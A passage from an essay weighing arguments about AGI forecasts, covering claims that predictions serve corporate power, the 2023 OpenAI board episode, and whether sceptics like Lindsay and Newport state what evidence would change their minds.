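3. The predictions also draw attention away from the harm that AI does now, for example to warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their pace and can get them fired.
4. The public should therefore treat the predictions as bids for power and ask who benefits from them.

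His most detailed evidence is the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed him over doubts about his candour. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The episode is good evidence that money and loyalty counted for more at OpenAI than its board's authority, but it provides no evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

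Altman has also said, of founders in general, that the most successful usually want to build "something closer to a religion" and find that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) quotes him but is mainly about political legitimacy. If AI policy depends on premises that only believers accept, it isn't really open to public debate, even if the premises turn out to be true.

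O'Sullivan says that forecasts have stayed surprisingly stable at five to 20 years away, which is close enough to justify investment but too far off for anyone to be held responsible. The surveys don't support this well, because the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys has moved much closer since 2016.

O'Sullivan's account of motives fits company heads better than people who want to stop them. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, which would devastate the companies. O'Sullivan could reply that even warnings have helped them, since Altman credited Yudkowsky in 2023 with getting many people at OpenAI interested in AGI. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid regulation, while Lindsay thinks they ask for safety regulation because it would hold back smaller competitors. Both are possible,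 but if strict rules and weak rules both count as proof that the companies are seeking power, the theory is too flexible, which is the same fault Heaven finds in AGI.

O'Sullivan also believes that the predictions can be self-fulfilling. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because he says his proposals, such as giving workers a say in the software that manages them, don't depend on whether AGI arrives. For the same reason, no benchmark result from 2026 can count against his argument. If anything, more capable AI makes it more urgent to ask who controls the companies that own it.

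### Confident denial

When Heaven told the AI researcher David Krueger that belief in AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger said this was "completely backwards". He expects AGI in perhaps five years and thinks those who deny it is coming are the ones relying on faith.

Some denials that AGI is coming are as hard to disprove as any prophecy that it is. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". One of his reasons comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay takes this to mean that they have no stake in the world and can't make moral commitments. It isn't clear what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong, since he can treat each new achievement, like chess and Go, as just another specific task that machines do better than people. To his credit, he defines AGI as a single system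 that exceeds people in every area of cognition, and he gives dates and a probability. If such a system appears by 2041, he will get almost the worst possible Brier score.

Extreme confidence also makes a person slow to respond to evidence, even if they reason perfectly. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2041 a 1 in 1,000 chance, and then sees a result that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The sceptic's probability should rise to only about 1 in 100. It would take three independent results of that strength to reach 50%. A sceptic who decides after each result that the task never required intelligence is treating the result as no evidence, so such results will never change their mind.

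Redefining intelligence is sometimes reasonable. When programs mastered chess and could do nothing else, the right conclusion was that chess needs less general intelligence than people had supposed. That conclusion is harder to defend for translation, essay writing, programming and mathematics when a single model can do them all.

Sceptics can show that they are learning rather than making excuses by naming in advance an achievement that would change their minds. Gary Marcus did something close to this when he agreed on a list of tasks for his bet with Miles Brundage. Newport has said that he will worry about how to enclose a dinosaur once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning one, but he hasn't said what would convince him.
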